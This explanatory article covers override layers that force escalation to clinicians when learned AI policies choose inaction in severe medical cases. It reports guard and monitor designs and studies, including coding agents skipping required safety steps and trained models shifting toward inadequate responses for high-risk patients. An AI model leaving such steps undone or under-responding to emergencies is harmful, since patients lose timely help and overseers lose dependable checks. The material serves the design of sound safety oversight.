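# Overrides that force escalation when an AI system does nothing in a severe case

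## What a forced escalation is, and how it differs from blocking an action

A forced escalation is a safety measure for AI systems that decide whether to act in each case. When the system decides to do nothing, or too little, in a case where delay can be fatal, a separate component overrides that decision and hands the case to a person or starts an emergency action. Most safety layers instead stop the system from doing something harmful.

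A hypothetical hospital sends heart patients home with a finger sensor for blood oxygen and a phone app that asks about symptoms. Each morning a program picks one of five options for each patient: no contact, a text message, a phone call, a nurse visit, or urgent review by a clinician. The program is a learned policy, a model trained on data (here, earlier patients' records) that chooses among several actions based on the state of a case. On Tuesday one patient's oxygen reading has dropped from 95 to 86 percent in two days, and she has told the app that she cannot sleep lying flat. Her breathing is failing, but the policy picks "no contact".

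That choice is inaction. The term also covers a response too weak or too late for the severity of the case. Severity is how much harm the patient faces, and how soon, if nobody steps in. For this patient, a text asking how she feels or a nurse visit on Friday would also be inaction. Chatbots that under-triage an emergency (rate it as less urgent than it is) fail in the same way, as did the automated test car that did not brake in time for a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. For most patients on most days, though, "no contact" is the right answer, so nobody can simply remove that option.

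Suppose the hospital adds an override layer, a component outside the learned policy that can replace the policy's choice. The layer acts when its trigger is met, which here means an oxygen reading below 88 percent on a day when the policy has chosen anything short of urgent review. It then takes its fallback action, which is to page the on-call clinician and to send an ambulance if nobody answers within ten minutes. The clinician is the responder, the person or team that receives the escalated case. Somebody must also hold override authority, the right to set, cancel or reverse an override. The medical director sets the threshold, and the on-call clinician may cancel the ambulance after speaking to the patient.

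Real designs come close to this. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an outreach system for patients just out of hospital that would choose among text messages, an AI voice agent, a nurse callback and a visit from a community health worker. *SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026) proposes a forced escalation outright, for software that delivers therapy. One module predicts how the patient will respond to each possible exercise. A second module removes any exercises that break rules set by medical experts, then picks from the rest. If the patient reports suicidal thoughts, or their mood falls below a set level, the second module can only alert a clinician or caregiver.

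### What a veto takes for granted

Striking out a forbidden exercise is a veto, an override that blocks an action the policy has proposed. After a veto the system does nothing, so the design relies on inaction being harmless. This reliance is explicit in robotics papers. In *HazardArena* (2026), which tests models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, the safety wrapper blocks actions by commanding zero motion. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives a robot with no acceptable action a sequence of fallbacks: brake to a stop, back out to an earlier position, plan again, and only then ask for a human operator. This design assumes that stopping is possible and safe in every state the robot is built to handle. In *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), the enforcement layer can "fail closed" on high-risk actions, denying execution when the safety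 check is uncertain or times out.

All of this is sensible for a robot arm above a table of glassware. In the outreach hospital, though, failing closed means not contacting the patient, which was already the policy's output.

Even a verdict called "escalate" can work as a veto. *POLAR* (2026), a safety layer for language-model agents that operate software tools, offers three verdicts: approve, veto and escalate. Under "escalate", the layer searches recent messages for the user's consent. If it finds none, it drops the action and asks for a yes or no, so nothing happens until somebody answers. Stopping an action can make results worse even when no life is at stake. With one small model, *POLAR*'s veto raised the average task reward from 0.351 to 0.462 on airline tasks but cut it from 0.213 to 0.113 on retail tasks.

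Singh and colleagues propose a supervisory layer that contains the medical version of this trap. Routine outreach runs automatically. Standard medication changes go to a clinician with a recommended default, which takes effect if the clinician does not answer within a set window. The riskiest and most uncertain decisions have no default, so no action follows until a clinician has reviewed them. That is prudent for starting a new drug, but for a patient whose breathing is failing, an unanswered message would have the same effect as "no contact". A forced escalation therefore needs a fallback action that goes ahead unless someone with override authority cancels it.

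Safety engineers have long treated a missing command as a hazard in its own right. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for analysing hazards in controlled systems, lists four ways a command can be unsafe: not giving it causes a hazard; giving it causes a hazard; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long. In the handbook's example of an aircraft's automatic brake, braking during a normal takeoff is dangerous, and so is failing to brake after landing, or braking too weakly or too late. A veto can prevent the braking during takeoff but can't supply the braking needed after landing.

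### Why a check on proposed actions misses an omission

A guard usually sits between a proposed action and its execution. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), guardrails intercept each tool call an agent proposes, then pass it, block it or return feedback. If the agent runs out of retries, they block the call permanently and alert a person. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, likewise describes guardrails for robots and vehicles as checking whether a proposed action is allowed.

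In the outreach hospital, this gate checks every outgoing text, call and booking. On Tuesday the policy picks "no contact", so nothing is sent and the gate never runs. Even a gate that judged messages perfectly would not help the patient, and the day's log would show no violations.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) formalises this limit by analysing a monitor that can remove a program's actions but cannot add any. The monitor's output is always a subword of the original sequence, meaning the same sequence with some items deleted. If the policy sent a text on Sunday and has done nothing since, the monitor can let the text through or delete it, but it cannot add an urgent review. A better detector does not help, because the monitor still cannot add actions.

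To correct inaction, a layer must be able to insert an action of its own. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a cruise-control example. A car moves at 10 metres per second, 95 metres behind another car that holds a steady 50 kilometres per hour, and the gap must stay above 10 metres. A faulty controller sends several commands to accelerate, the last at 9 seconds, and then sends nothing new. Without correction, the car ends up too close. The added layer delays the first acceleration to 1.29 seconds, inserts a "cruise" command at 5.22, suppresses the acceleration at 9, and inserts "decelerate" at 10.67. At both insertions, the controller had sent no command that the layer could block. The layer could time the insertions because it had equations for how speed and distance would change. Nobody has equations that good for a heart patient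 at home, so her override layer must rely on thresholds and predictions that are sometimes wrong.

Inserting an action also requires a system that lets the enforcer trigger it. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) points out that, for software that enforces privacy rules, the actions an enforcer can cause or suppress depend on the system's functions and on its interface with the enforcer. If the hospital's layer can only delete outgoing messages, it cannot page anyone, whatever it has detected.

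Because "no contact" is itself an output of the policy, the hospital could improve on checking every message by checking every decision. *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn in the real world, tests the learned policy's proposal at every time step and replaces a risky one with an action from a separate recovery policy. Applied to outreach, such a check would catch "no contact" if its risk model rated waiting as dangerous. It would still miss cases where the program crashes or drops the patient from its list, because then there is no decision to check. A trigger that checks the patient's state on a fixed schedule covers those cases too. Singh and colleagues include a slow version. If a patient with high blood pressure shows no meaningful improvement after 8 weeks, or one with type 2 diabetes after 16, the system steps up outreach and sends the case to a clinician with raised priority.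 Those intervals are far too long for a patient whose breathing is failing, but the timer runs even when the program proposes nothing.

*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often existing guards miss a required safety step that a coding agent has not performed, such as deleting a secret key after use. The paper calls such a step an "obligation". Among runs of the model GLM-5.3 that produced working code, 56.92 percent had a safety failure involving an unfulfilled obligation and 30.00 percent had one involving a forbidden action, though another language model assigned those labels. On a separate set of 240 runs that human engineers had checked, none of three existing guard models found more than 5.60 percent of the missing steps, and one flagged nothing in any run. A guard that Feng and colleagues trained to detect missing steps found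 57.52 percent.

In a later test, that guard ran when an agent first tried to finish and gave the agent a list of the missing steps. The share of 186 tasks completed both correctly and safely rose from 6.5 to 15.1 percent, compared with 8.1 percent when the agent got only a general reminder to recheck its work. So a check can find omissions if something other than a proposed action triggers it. The agent could still ignore this advice, which a forced escalation does not allow.

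### The four links between a trigger and help

Firing the override layer does not yet help the patient. Someone or something must detect that the case is severe, decide to override the inaction, notify a responder, and the responder must act in time. In the example, the reading of 86 has to reach the layer, the rule has to replace "no contact", the page has to reach a clinician who is on duty, and treatment has to start while it can still work. The chance that a severe case gets help is the product of the four, each conditional on the ones before it:

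P(help) = P(detect) × P(decide | detect) × P(notify | decide) × P(respond in time | notify)

If each link has an illustrative 0.9 probability of success, the product is about 0.66. Out of 100 severe cases, 27 never reach a responder, and in another 7 the page arrives but help comes too late. A perfect detector would raise the number of cases that get help in time from 66 to only 73.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes a similar point about oversight of AI agents, using a path of seven stages from permission to contestation. A system can have every safety feature on a checklist and still fail, because the path breaks "at its weakest missing connection". For instance, a validator may inspect the result but have no authority to stop anything. In medicine, the later stages can be very weak. Singh and colleagues define execution intensity as the probability that a recommendation is carried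 out, calculated by multiplying the organisation's capacity to deliver it by the clinician's willingness to start it. The financial modelling they cite assumes rates of 25 percent for programmes that work through payers and 50 percent for those embedded with care providers. These assumptions concern routine chronic care, and an emergency page should do better, but designers have no basis for assuming a rate of 100 percent.

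### Misses, false escalations and who bears them

An override layer can fail to escalate a severe case in time, which is a miss, or escalate a case that did not need it, which is a false escalation. A false escalation can happen when the sensor slips off a healthy patient's finger and reads 84. Raising the hospital's threshold from 88 to 92 would reduce misses but add false escalations, and lowering it would do the reverse.

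If the system fails to escalate a severe case, the patient bears the harm and may die. A false escalation does less harm but affects more people: the patient who gets an ambulance she did not need, the clinician who answers the page, and whoever else was waiting for that clinician. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that giving an outreach call to one person can delay service for another. Zhao also warns of alert fatigue, in which staff stop attending to alarms after too many needless ones, which can cause harm even when the underlying model is accurate. False escalations can therefore delay responses to severe cases.

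Some designs treat this error as almost harmless. *AgentTrust* (2026), a layer that screens the actions of AI agents, guarantees that it never blocks a harmless action outright. At worst, such an action gets "a caution or a human glance", and this held over a replay of 45,000 actions. The guarantee limits the effect of each wrong flag but not the number of flags a person has to review, which matters a great deal on a ward with one clinician on call.

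### Direct and indirect evidence

Few studies directly test a forced escalation around a learned policy. Zhao calls healthcare reinforcement learning (training policies by reward) "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". Singh and colleagues simulated their treatment policies but left the routing of cases to clinicians for a later test in real use. Rim simulated 100 virtual patients with depression over 56 days and found no unsafe days, compared with 51.7 percent of days under a policy without safety limits. The simulation measured engagement, mood and unsafe days, so it does not show whether an alert would reach a clinician or what the clinician would do next.

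Some of the best measurements come instead from systems that correct human inaction, such as hospital alarms that summon a team when ward staff have not called one. We call these results indirect evidence. They are most relevant to notification and response, which involve much the same people and pagers whether the system corrects a human or an AI. They are less relevant to detection and decision, because a nurse who has not called may know something that is missing from the record, while a learned policy can repeat one omission across every patient with similar readings.

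## Why training can produce inaction in severe cases: past records and simulation

There are four ways ordinary training can lead a learned policy to choose "no contact" for a patient whose breathing is failing, even without a bug. Severe cases may barely affect the average reward. The reward may include a penalty for every action. Methods that learn from past records give lower value estimates to actions that staff rarely took. And the records can make treatment look deadly, because clinicians gave more of it to sicker patients. Researchers have studied these effects in simulators, where they know the best action for every case, and in hospital records, which cover real patients but don't show what would have happened under a different decision.

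### Mild cases dominate the average

Training usually maximises the average reward over all cases. If a fraction q of cases is severe, that average is

J = (1 − q) × V(mild) + q × V(severe)

where V is the mean reward in each group. Suppose 1 in 100 of the outreach hospital's decisions concerns a severe case. A change that costs each severe patient a full point of reward still raises J if it gains slightly more than 0.01 points for each mild patient. A designer can counter this with a very large penalty for severe failures, but the policy then depends on how large a number somebody chose.

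Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, produced this effect in a simulator. They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model, on three tasks: reviewing requests for repeat prescriptions, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and setting the dose of a blood thinner. Each case starts with most of the facts hidden. The model can ask about one finding at a time, such as declining kidney function, and must then choose a final action. Its reward is the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each question. Murphy and Saenz set all the simulator's probabilities themselves, so they could calculate the best strategy.

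On the prescription task, the model first learned from 800 example conversations. It then made eight attempts at each case, and reinforcement learning shifted it towards the better-scoring ones. One version rewarded only the outcome, while another gave extra credit, during training only, for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. The test used 60 new cases, 7 of them high-risk.

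| Prescription model | Mean reward, all cases | Mean reward, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | +0.386 | +0.151 | 2.2 |
| After the example conversations | +0.318 | +0.195 | 2.8 |
| Then rewarded for outcomes only | +0.431 | +0.032 | 1.3 |
| Then rewarded for outcomes and useful questions | +0.415 | +0.043 | 1.6 |

Reinforcement learning raised the overall score but left high-risk patients worse off than before any training. With outcome-only rewards, losses on the 7 high-risk cases lowered the overall mean by only about 0.02, while gains on the other 53 raised it by about 0.13. A version that also rewarded useful questions still scored +0.205 on high-risk cases at an early checkpoint, but further training eliminated its advantage.

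These figures come from one training run per version, and seven cases are very few. The high-risk score also combines all kinds of wrong action, so it does not show how many of the seven cases the model failed to escalate.

The pain task shows an inadequate response more clearly. Murphy and Saenz repeated the outcome-only training three times. The overall mean rose from +0.251 to +0.285, while the high-risk mean fell from +0.160 to +0.098, though the test set had only two high-risk cases. In one of them, a patient has abdominal pain, and the best strategy is to check four findings and start emergency treatment, which earns a reward of 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which earned 0.17. A middling action works well enough in common cases, and triage chatbots make a similar error when they rate emergencies towards the middle of the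 scale.

### A charge for every action

Penalizing actions is reasonable, since questions take time and nurses are scarce. But if an action carries a penalty of c and prevents harm worth B in a severe case, the policy should act only when the probability of severity exceeds c/B. Suppose a nurse visit carries a penalty of 1 and prevents harm worth 20. The policy then sends a nurse to anyone with more than a 5 percent chance of being severe. If the reward counts hospital admissions but leaves out deaths at home, B might shrink to 5. The threshold then rises to 20 percent, and a patient with a 10 percent chance of being severe gets no visit.

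In the prescription task, the model trained on outcomes alone asked 1.5 fewer questions per case, which reduced its question penalties by about 0.045. That is less than half of the 0.113 rise in its mean reward, so it must also have chosen better final actions on the common cases. Penalising questions does not always lead to inaction. On the blood-thinner task, outcome-only training halved the number of questions, yet the score for patients at high risk of clots rose from +0.396 to +0.627. The model had learned to treat aggressively without checking much. When questions are penalised, training favours whichever action earns the most reward without the answers, and in some tasks that action is strong treatment.

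Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning and Inference-Time Deliberation for Efficiency-First Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalised the use of staff time in a policy for outreach to patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Their data, from the outreach company Waymark, covered 2.77 million past decisions about roughly 168,000 patients. Staff had nine options, ranging from text messages to home visits and escalation. With no penalty for effort, the policy's expected effort was 16.0 units. A small penalty cut that to 1.18, and a larger one cut it to 1.00, the level of the contact that takes the least effort.

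Estimated value fell from −0.131 to −0.153 over the same range, on a scale where zero means no emergency visits or hospital stays. A programme manager might accept 17 percent more estimated harm for 94 percent less effort. But the average does not show whether the extra harm fell on the few patients who needed a visit.

A penalty can also be more selective. Li, Liu and Kang (2026), in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, studied herbal treatment for a chronic bowel disease and penalised stronger treatment only when the disease was inactive and did not need it. Their policy still recommended stronger treatment as a marker of gut inflammation rose.

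### Rarely seen actions get marked down

Offline learning trains a policy only on stored records, without letting it try actions out. The records support decent estimates of the value of actions that staff often took, but the estimate for a rare action may be far too high. A policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick overestimated ones. Designers therefore make the estimates pessimistic. In their efficiency study, Basu and colleagues train several value models, average the models' estimates, and subtract a multiple of the spread between them.

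Suppose the outreach hospital subtracts half the spread from each average estimate. For a severe patient, the models' estimates for urgent review average −0.10, with a spread of 0.30 because the records contain few such reviews. Their estimates for "no contact" average −0.20, with a spread of 0.02. After the deduction, urgent review scores −0.25 and "no contact" scores −0.21, so the policy picks "no contact" even though urgent review has the better average estimate. This pessimism makes sense for an untested drug, but it favours inaction wherever staff usually did nothing.

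Another safeguard penalises the policy for departing from what clinicians did in the records. This prevents wild recommendations, but it also trains the policy to copy any habit clinicians had of leaving severely ill patients untreated.

In the extreme case, the training data has no examples of an action. For the pain task, Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk case from the example conversations, and the model never chose emergency treatment. When they kept 30 percent of those cases, the model chose it in 21 percent of attempts. This second model's mean reward looked good overall, at +0.337, but was −0.285 on high-risk cases.

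Two forms of reinforcement learning then raised the high-risk score to +0.092 and +0.040 but did not fix the behaviour. Before this training, the model came close to the best possible result in at least one of 12 attempts for each of the 14 high-risk patients in the test. Afterwards, it did so for only 2 of them under one method and 5 under the other. This model could practise in a simulator, which an offline learner cannot do.

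### What safety filters leave behind

Two other studies of the Waymark records add a filter meant to keep policies safe. In *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether an emergency visit or hospital stay would soon follow a decision. They set a limit at the 90th percentile of predicted risk (3.77 percent) and dropped every decision above it before training the policy. Harm followed 1.82 percent of all decisions but only 1.15 percent of those that remained, a relative reduction of about 37 percent.

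That reduction does not mean the filter prevented any harm. The risk model scores the patient's condition, not the action, so the filter discards decisions made when patients were in most danger, whatever staff did for them. The reported figures imply that the discarded 12 percent of decisions had a harm rate of about 6.7 percent and included about 44 percent of all harmful outcomes. The policy then learned from the remaining decisions, so it has to extrapolate from patients who were not in serious danger to those who are.

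In the efficiency study, the policy cannot choose any action whose predicted harm reaches the limit. If an operator lowers the limit from, say, 4 percent to 3 percent, the forbidden actions stay forbidden and others may join them, so the set of permitted actions can shrink but not grow. Penalties for uncertainty or staff time change the ranking of actions without removing any.

Both papers place the limit at the (1 − α) quantile of predicted risk, so a smaller α raises the limit and lets more through, as an appendix to the efficiency paper proves. But both papers describe a smaller α as stricter, so an operator who followed the main text would lower α when they meant to tighten the filter.

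In the efficiency study, the filter compares each action's predicted risk with that action's own limit, a chosen percentile of its predicted risk among similar past cases. The standard risk model adds a contribution from the patient's condition to a contribution from the action. The action's contribution raises the patient's score and the limit equally, so it cancels out. The filter therefore tests only whether this patient is in more danger than most similar patients, and the result is the same for all nine actions. If the model works as described, with no terms that combine condition and action, the filter removes every action or none. Patients who stand out as high-risk would then normally lose every option, including escalation. The study also allows a tree-based risk model, which can separate the actions.

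The efficiency paper has the policy take the highest-scoring permitted action but gives no rule for when the list of permitted actions is empty. The paper on the hybrid method gives no fallback either. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which sets separate risk limits for different groups of patients, gives the clearest answer. Its examples of possible actions include "deferral/no-op when no safe action is identified". It also suggests an option to reject recommendations when a patient's predicted risk reaches the limit.

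The documented fallback is therefore to do nothing or make no recommendation. Care teams make the final decision in this design, so a coordinator who noticed the patient could still act. But none of the three papers describes a rule that sends a case to a clinician when the filter has removed every option.

One result in the efficiency paper may reflect this gap. With its filter on and no penalty for effort, the full system had an estimated value of almost exactly zero, which would mean no harm at all, at an expected effort of 0.05 units. Even the contact requiring the least effort takes about 1 unit. Expected effort could be that low if the filter often left no action and the evaluation counted doing nothing as effortless and harmless. This is only a guess, because Basu and colleagues do not explain the figure, but readers have reason to doubt an estimate that a policy prevents every hospital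 stay with almost no effort.

### Sicker patients received more treatment

Even with plenty of data and no filter, a learner can wrongly conclude that treatment increases the risk of death. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half are severely ill, which a nurse at the bedside can see and the records don't show. Clinicians treat 80 percent of the severe patients and 20 percent of the mild ones. Treatment lowers the death rate from 40 to 30 percent among severe patients and from 4 to 3 percent among mild ones.

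| Patients | Treated | Deaths if treated | Untreated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| 500 mild | 100 | 3 (3%) | 400 | 16 (4%) |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 123 (24.6%) | 500 | 56 (11.2%) |

A learner without access to severity has only the bottom row of the table. Treated patients die at 24.6 percent and untreated patients at 11.2 percent, so it learns not to treat, although treatment helps both severe and non-severe patients. This distortion, called confounding, arises because 80 percent of treated patients are severe cases, compared with 20 percent of untreated patients.

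Treating everyone would lead to 165 deaths per 1,000 patients, and treating nobody would lead to 220. The clinicians, who treat selectively, have 179. A policy that learned "never treat" from these records would therefore cause 41 more deaths per 1,000 patients than the clinicians it replaced. Adding a million records of the same kind would only increase confidence in the same wrong answer. Correcting it would require a record of what the nurse saw.

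Real data rarely allow such a clear diagnosis. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used 47,144 intensive-care stays to train policies that recommend hourly doses of opioids and sedatives. They trained one policy only to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge, with death weighted ten times as heavily as pain. On stays held back for testing, they measured how closely clinicians' doses matched each policy's. Mortality tended to be higher when the doses were closer to the pain-only policy's (a rank correlation of 0.119) and lower when they were closer to the joint policy's (−0.316).

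The pain-only policy gave more opioids to patients with more other illnesses, while the joint policy gave those patients less. The study is a warning about leaving survival out of the reward, but the suspected error is too much treatment rather than inaction. Confounding may also explain part of the result. The pain-only policy's doses resembled those that clinicians gave to sicker patients, so its agreement with clinicians would be higher among patients who were more likely to die regardless of dose. The joint policy's agreement with clinicians was lower for patients with more illnesses, which would produce the opposite correlation. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge this kind of confounding and call their findings preliminary.

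### Penalising failures to act: the AI Clinician

An older project tried to train unsafe choices out of a policy. The AI Clinician, first published in 2018, recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Its original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four unsafe scenarios with clinical experts' help and counted how often they occurred across 984,269 recorded decision points.

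| Scenario | Type of error | Points at risk | Share where clinicians made the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: very low blood pressure, no vasopressor and little or no fluid | Failure to act | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| B: high blood pressure, maximum vasopressor dose | Overtreatment | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C: low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid, no fluid given | Failure to act | 661 | 53.8% |
| D: normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid, maximum fluid dose | Overtreatment | 9,409 | 37.4% |

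Most of the clinicians' unsafe decisions were failures to act, and scenario A alone accounted for roughly seven in ten. The original AI Clinician did better than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in scenario C was not statistically significant.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, a figure they chose by trial and error. Clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions in the records. At the same decision points, the original system made 20,079 unsafe recommendations and the retrained one made 18,929. The retrained system chose low doses of vasopressors more often, which may mean that it left low blood pressure untreated less often. Still, the penalty reduced unsafe recommendations by only about 6 percent. Zhao warns against expressing strict clinical rules only as large negative rewards, because the optimiser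 can break a rule when other rewards outweigh the penalty. This is one reason to consider a layer outside the policy.

It is also unclear how many of these decisions were mistakes. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less sick, and may have done so on purpose. If those patients recovered, the records would make inaction look safer than it is for a sicker patient. Some dying patients also remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. Clinicians may have deliberately stopped treating these patients' blood pressure, and the patients' deaths would make inaction look more dangerous than it is. Festor and colleagues did not compare the outcomes of safe and unsafe decisions, because that would have required estimating the effects of choices nobody made.

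### Judging a new policy by old decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy, usually that of human staff, to estimate how well a different policy would have done. Much of the evidence for healthcare policies comes from this method, because trying an unproven policy on patients would be unethical.

One method, importance sampling, reweights the records. Each patient's outcome counts more if the new policy would have been more likely to make the same decisions than the staff were:

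weight = product over all steps of [probability under new policy ÷ probability under staff]

Suppose staff requested urgent review in 2 percent of cases like that of the heart patient, and a new policy always requests it. Each matching record then gets a weight of 50. Among 100 such patients, only two records match, so the estimate depends entirely on those two. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is 100 percent if both patients lived and 50 percent if one died. If the decision is made once a day for three days, a record that matches on all three days gets a weight of 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000.

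A second method fits a model of future reward and uses it to fill the gaps. Its estimates are steadier, but they depend on the model's assumptions where records are scarce. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two. Zhao advises researchers to report several estimators and treat agreement among them as a useful check, while remembering that the estimators may share assumptions.

All three methods assume that the record contains everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. This assumption fails for the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, because their records omit severity. To evaluate "never treat", importance sampling keeps the untreated patients and doubles their weight, since half of all patients went untreated. It predicts 112 deaths, but the true number is 220. Switching to either of the other methods would not help, because they use the same data.

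Rare severe cases also have little effect on the average. In the study with separate risk limits, Basu and colleagues compared four policies whose estimated values differed by less than 0.0002. They attribute the small differences to the rarity of harm, which made nearly all rewards zero, and to a value model that used few features. A doubly robust estimate for their main policy had a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.171 to −0.144. If a policy lowered the reward by half a point for 2 percent of patients, the average would fall by only 0.01, which is less than the width of that interval.

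The estimates also depend on the reward function. Off-policy evaluation valued the AI Clinician's original policy at 99.5, the retrained policy at 90 and the clinicians at about 0. The retrained policy made fewer unsafe recommendations but had a lower value, as Festor and colleagues expected, because its reward included the new penalties. Li and colleagues estimated a mean reward of 0.552 for their colitis policy and 0.063 for clinicians, who were not trying to maximize that reward.

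Old records also cannot show how clinicians would respond to a policy's recommendations, because those recommendations did not exist when the clinicians made their decisions. Clinicians may accept a recommendation, change it, delay it or ignore it, so what the patient receives depends on both the policy and the clinician. Zhao describes this as a joint human–AI policy.

Suppose the "never treat" policy advises clinicians on the same 1,000 patients, and they overrule it for 60 percent of the severe patients and 10 percent of the mild ones. About 190 patients would die, fewer than the 220 if clinicians always obeyed but more than the 179 without any advice, because some clinicians who would have treated a severe patient now do not treat them. The off-policy estimate is still 112. Both override rates are invented, and the only way to learn the real ones is to watch clinicians use the system.

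## When forcing escalation lowers expected harm: the calculation

The designer of an override layer has to decide how likely a severe case must be before the layer fires. They can set this threshold by comparing expected harm (the harm of each outcome multiplied by its probability) with and without escalation.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a case is severe, L the harm if nobody acts, and e the share of that harm that an escalation averts. Each escalation also imposes a burden, c, whether or not the case is severe. This burden includes the responder's time and, averaged over all escalations, the harm to people who did not need one.

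Doing nothing has an expected harm of pL. Escalating reduces this to p(1 − e)L but adds c. Escalation is better when

p(1 − e)L + c < pL, which simplifies to p > c/(eL)

Suppose c is 1 unit and L is 200. If an escalation averts half the harm (e = 0.5), the break-even probability is 1/(0.5 × 200), or 1 percent. If it averts only a tenth (e = 0.1), the break-even probability rises to 5 percent. A penalty for acting builds the same comparison into a learned policy, but the override's designer can write the numbers down and include deaths that the policy's reward left out.

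Doctors use a similar rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) divide the harm of treatment by the product of the untreated disease's harm and the share of that harm that treatment prevents. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea to other decisions, including referral to a higher level of care, which closely resembles escalation.

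Computer scientists study this choice under the name "learning to defer", in which a model either decides a case or passes it to an expert. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that if all mistakes count equally, the model should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also allow for a penalty each time the model defers.

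The expert's own mistakes can raise the threshold for escalation considerably. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a rule for a junior AI agent that can hand its task to a senior one. At the last step of a task, the junior agent should escalate if its chance of being wrong exceeds the senior agent's chance of being wrong plus c/L. With c = 1 and L = 200, the threshold is 0.5 percent if the senior agent is never wrong, and 2.5 percent if it is wrong once in 50 cases.

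### An override that pays off at one value of e and not at another

Suppose a policy leaves 9,000 cases at "no action", and 10 of them are severe. An override catches 9 of the 10 and also fires on 2 percent of the rest, which adds about 180 false escalations. Only 4.8 percent of its 189 escalations are correct, which is well above the 1 percent break-even for e = 0.5 but just below the 5 percent break-even for e = 0.1.

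At e = 0.5, the override averts 9 × 100 = 900 units of harm and causes 189. At e = 0.1, it averts only 180 units and still causes 189, which makes it slightly harmful overall. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes from the weaker response.

Escalations can be worth making on average even when some of them are not. Suppose a stricter trigger would catch 8 of the severe cases with only 60 false escalations.

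| Trigger | Severe cases caught | False escalations | Share right | Net benefit at e = 0.5 | Net benefit at e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 60 | 11.8% | +732 | +92 |
| Loose | 9 | 180 | 4.8% | +711 | −9 |

Moving from the strict trigger to the loose one adds 121 escalations, of which only one (0.8 percent) is right. That rate is below even the 1 percent break-even. At e = 0.5, the loose trigger is better than no override, but the strict one is better still. At e = 0.1, switching from loose to strict turns a small loss into a gain. Designers should therefore compare the break-even with the marginal case, which is the case least likely to need escalation that still sets off the trigger.

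Real predictions show the same gap between average and marginal cases. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model that uses data from the first six hours of an intensive-care stay to predict death within 30 days. When the model flagged 10 of every 100 patients, it identified 52 percent of the deaths, and 55 percent of its flags were correct. Identifying 90 percent of the deaths required 37 flags per 100 patients, and 26 percent of those were correct. By subtraction, only about 15 percent of the 27 extra flags were correct. In a second database, identifying 90 percent required 75 flags per 100 patients, so a threshold that suits one hospital may produce more flags than another can handle.

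### More escalations make each one less useful

The share of harm averted, e, depends on how busy the responders are. Suppose the 9,000 decisions all come from one day, and a single clinician is always on duty and needs six minutes on average per escalation. If escalations arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution (mostly short, with a few very long), a standard queueing formula gives

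average response time = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of escalations the clinician can handle per hour, which is 10, and λ is the number that arrive per hour. The strict trigger sends 2.8 per hour, and the clinician finishes each one an average of about 8 minutes after the page. The loose trigger sends 7.9 per hour, which raises the average to 28 minutes, even though the clinician is still idle for a fifth of the day.

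Suppose the 8-minute response averts 50 percent of the harm and the 28-minute response averts 35 percent. Loosening the trigger then prevents 70 units of harm to the ninth severe patient. But the slower response adds 30 units for each of the other eight, or 240, and the extra escalations add another 121. Total harm rises by 291 units, compared with 21 when e stayed fixed.

Delay adds an average of about 2 units of harm to each of the 121 extra escalations. This raises the break-even for these cases from 1 percent to about 3/70, or 4.3 percent. The hospital therefore has to account for its staff numbers when it sets its threshold, and real figures for c would have to include the alert burden that hospitals measure.

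*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this rule for a language model that can send questions to a queue of experts. The model should send a question only if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the marginal cost of deferral. The cost of deferral includes the expert's work and the expected rise in future costs from a longer queue, so the threshold changes with the backlog. In a test on medical questions, ignoring the queue did no harm when experts cleared each question before the next arrived, but it raised costs once questions piled up.

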